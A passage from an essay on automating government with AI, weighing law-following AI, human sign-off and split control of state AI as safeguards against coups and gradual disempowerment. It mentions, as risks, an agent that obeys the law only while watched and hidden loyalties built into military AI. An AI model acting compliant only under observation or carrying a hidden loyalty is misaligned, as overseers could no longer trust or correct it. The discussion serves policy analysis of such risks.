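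O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on the AI agent without making it a person with rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law, where entities without legal personality, such as an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, can owe tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that making developers and users liable for an agent's acts would also help, but they think liability is a weak safeguard in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being sued.

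The proposal for law-following AI reverses Hobbes's view of officials. Hobbes's minister can do nothing against the sovereign's command, which makes him rather like a henchman. Hobbes does allow subjects a few refusals, but mostly to protect their own lives. A law-following AI has no life to protect in his sense, and would refuse an order because it is illegal.

How well law-following software would prevent abuses of power depends on the law. Yoon's decree banned the National Assembly from meeting, which the constitution did not allow, so a law-following drone would have had good grounds not to deploy. But Arendt observed that murder was lawful in Nazi Germany, and a law-following agent there would have reliably carried out the murders. Some people who refused orders in such states did so because they thought the law was wrong.

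Someone also has to check that the agent follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that governments must verify this before giving an agent power, including by testing whether it obeys the law when told not to. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent might comply only while it is being watched. If the ruler's own staff run the tests and control the updates, they can approve a henchman. Law-following AI is still a new idea. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on it, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus.

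Requiring human sign-off keeps someone in the process who can refuse an order on grounds of conscience, but perhaps only one person. If an order needs ten soldiers and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. If software does the soldiers' work and one equally reluctant officer has to approve it, the chance of a refusal falls to 10 per cent. The ruler can reduce it further by choosing the officer. Sign-off also takes time, which is a disadvantage in a war. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the harder people will try to get around it.

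A third possibility is to split control, so that no one person can direct all of a state's AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest buying military systems from several developers, which would make it harder to build one hidden loyalty into the whole army. A legislature could also require, say, three of five officials from different institutions to approve any use of armed drones inside the country. But the officials could collude. La Boétie's tyrant had to satisfy a handful of people who in turn had to satisfy thousands, whereas a plotter here would need to win over only three officials, who would have nobody beneath them to satisfy.

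Hobbes would have disliked split control most of all, since he blamed divided power for civil war and thought a body in which every member had a veto was unfit to fight. Requiring approval from three of five officials would partly meet his objection, because no single official could block a decision. Split control still seems the best of these protections against a coup, because it doesn't rely on one officer's conscience or on a correctly trained machine. It could also be combined with law-following AI, if a court rather than the president's office tested the software. Neither would do much about gradual disempowerment, since all five officials might approve every step.

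### What people might gain

Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated government to bring benefits, including less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Someone who works nights could settle a tax question at three in the morning in her own language. The builder who lost the bridge contract could have her own AI agent, which might find the misread date within minutes and file an appeal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing such AI delegates to represent people's interests.

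Some of these benefits are hard to separate from the dangers. Software with no personal interests will not take bribes, but for the same reason it will not risk a career to warn that a decision is wrong. A government could try to keep the honesty and make up for the missing warnings by using law-following AI and making appeals easy. Human officials have often shown neither honesty nor courage, so an automated office could be an improvement without being perfect.

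The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), written from a broadly libertarian position, describes the state as "a kind of tragic necessity", which people tolerate because civilisation is impossible without it. The paper raises the larger hope that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilisation possible. Bullock, Hammond and Krier are more worried, and warn in a 2025 paper on AI and free societies that advanced AI could produce a despotic Leviathan, or an absent one if private groups with powerful AI leave the state too weak to govern.

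Suppose two neighbours stop paying taxes and each buys protection from a different AI system. They quarrel over a fence, and each system rules that the land belongs to its own customer. The systems might accept an arbitrator, as companies from different countries often do. But if one neighbour rejects the ruling, somebody must be able to enforce it against both him and his system, and Hobbes would have called that enforcer the sovereign.
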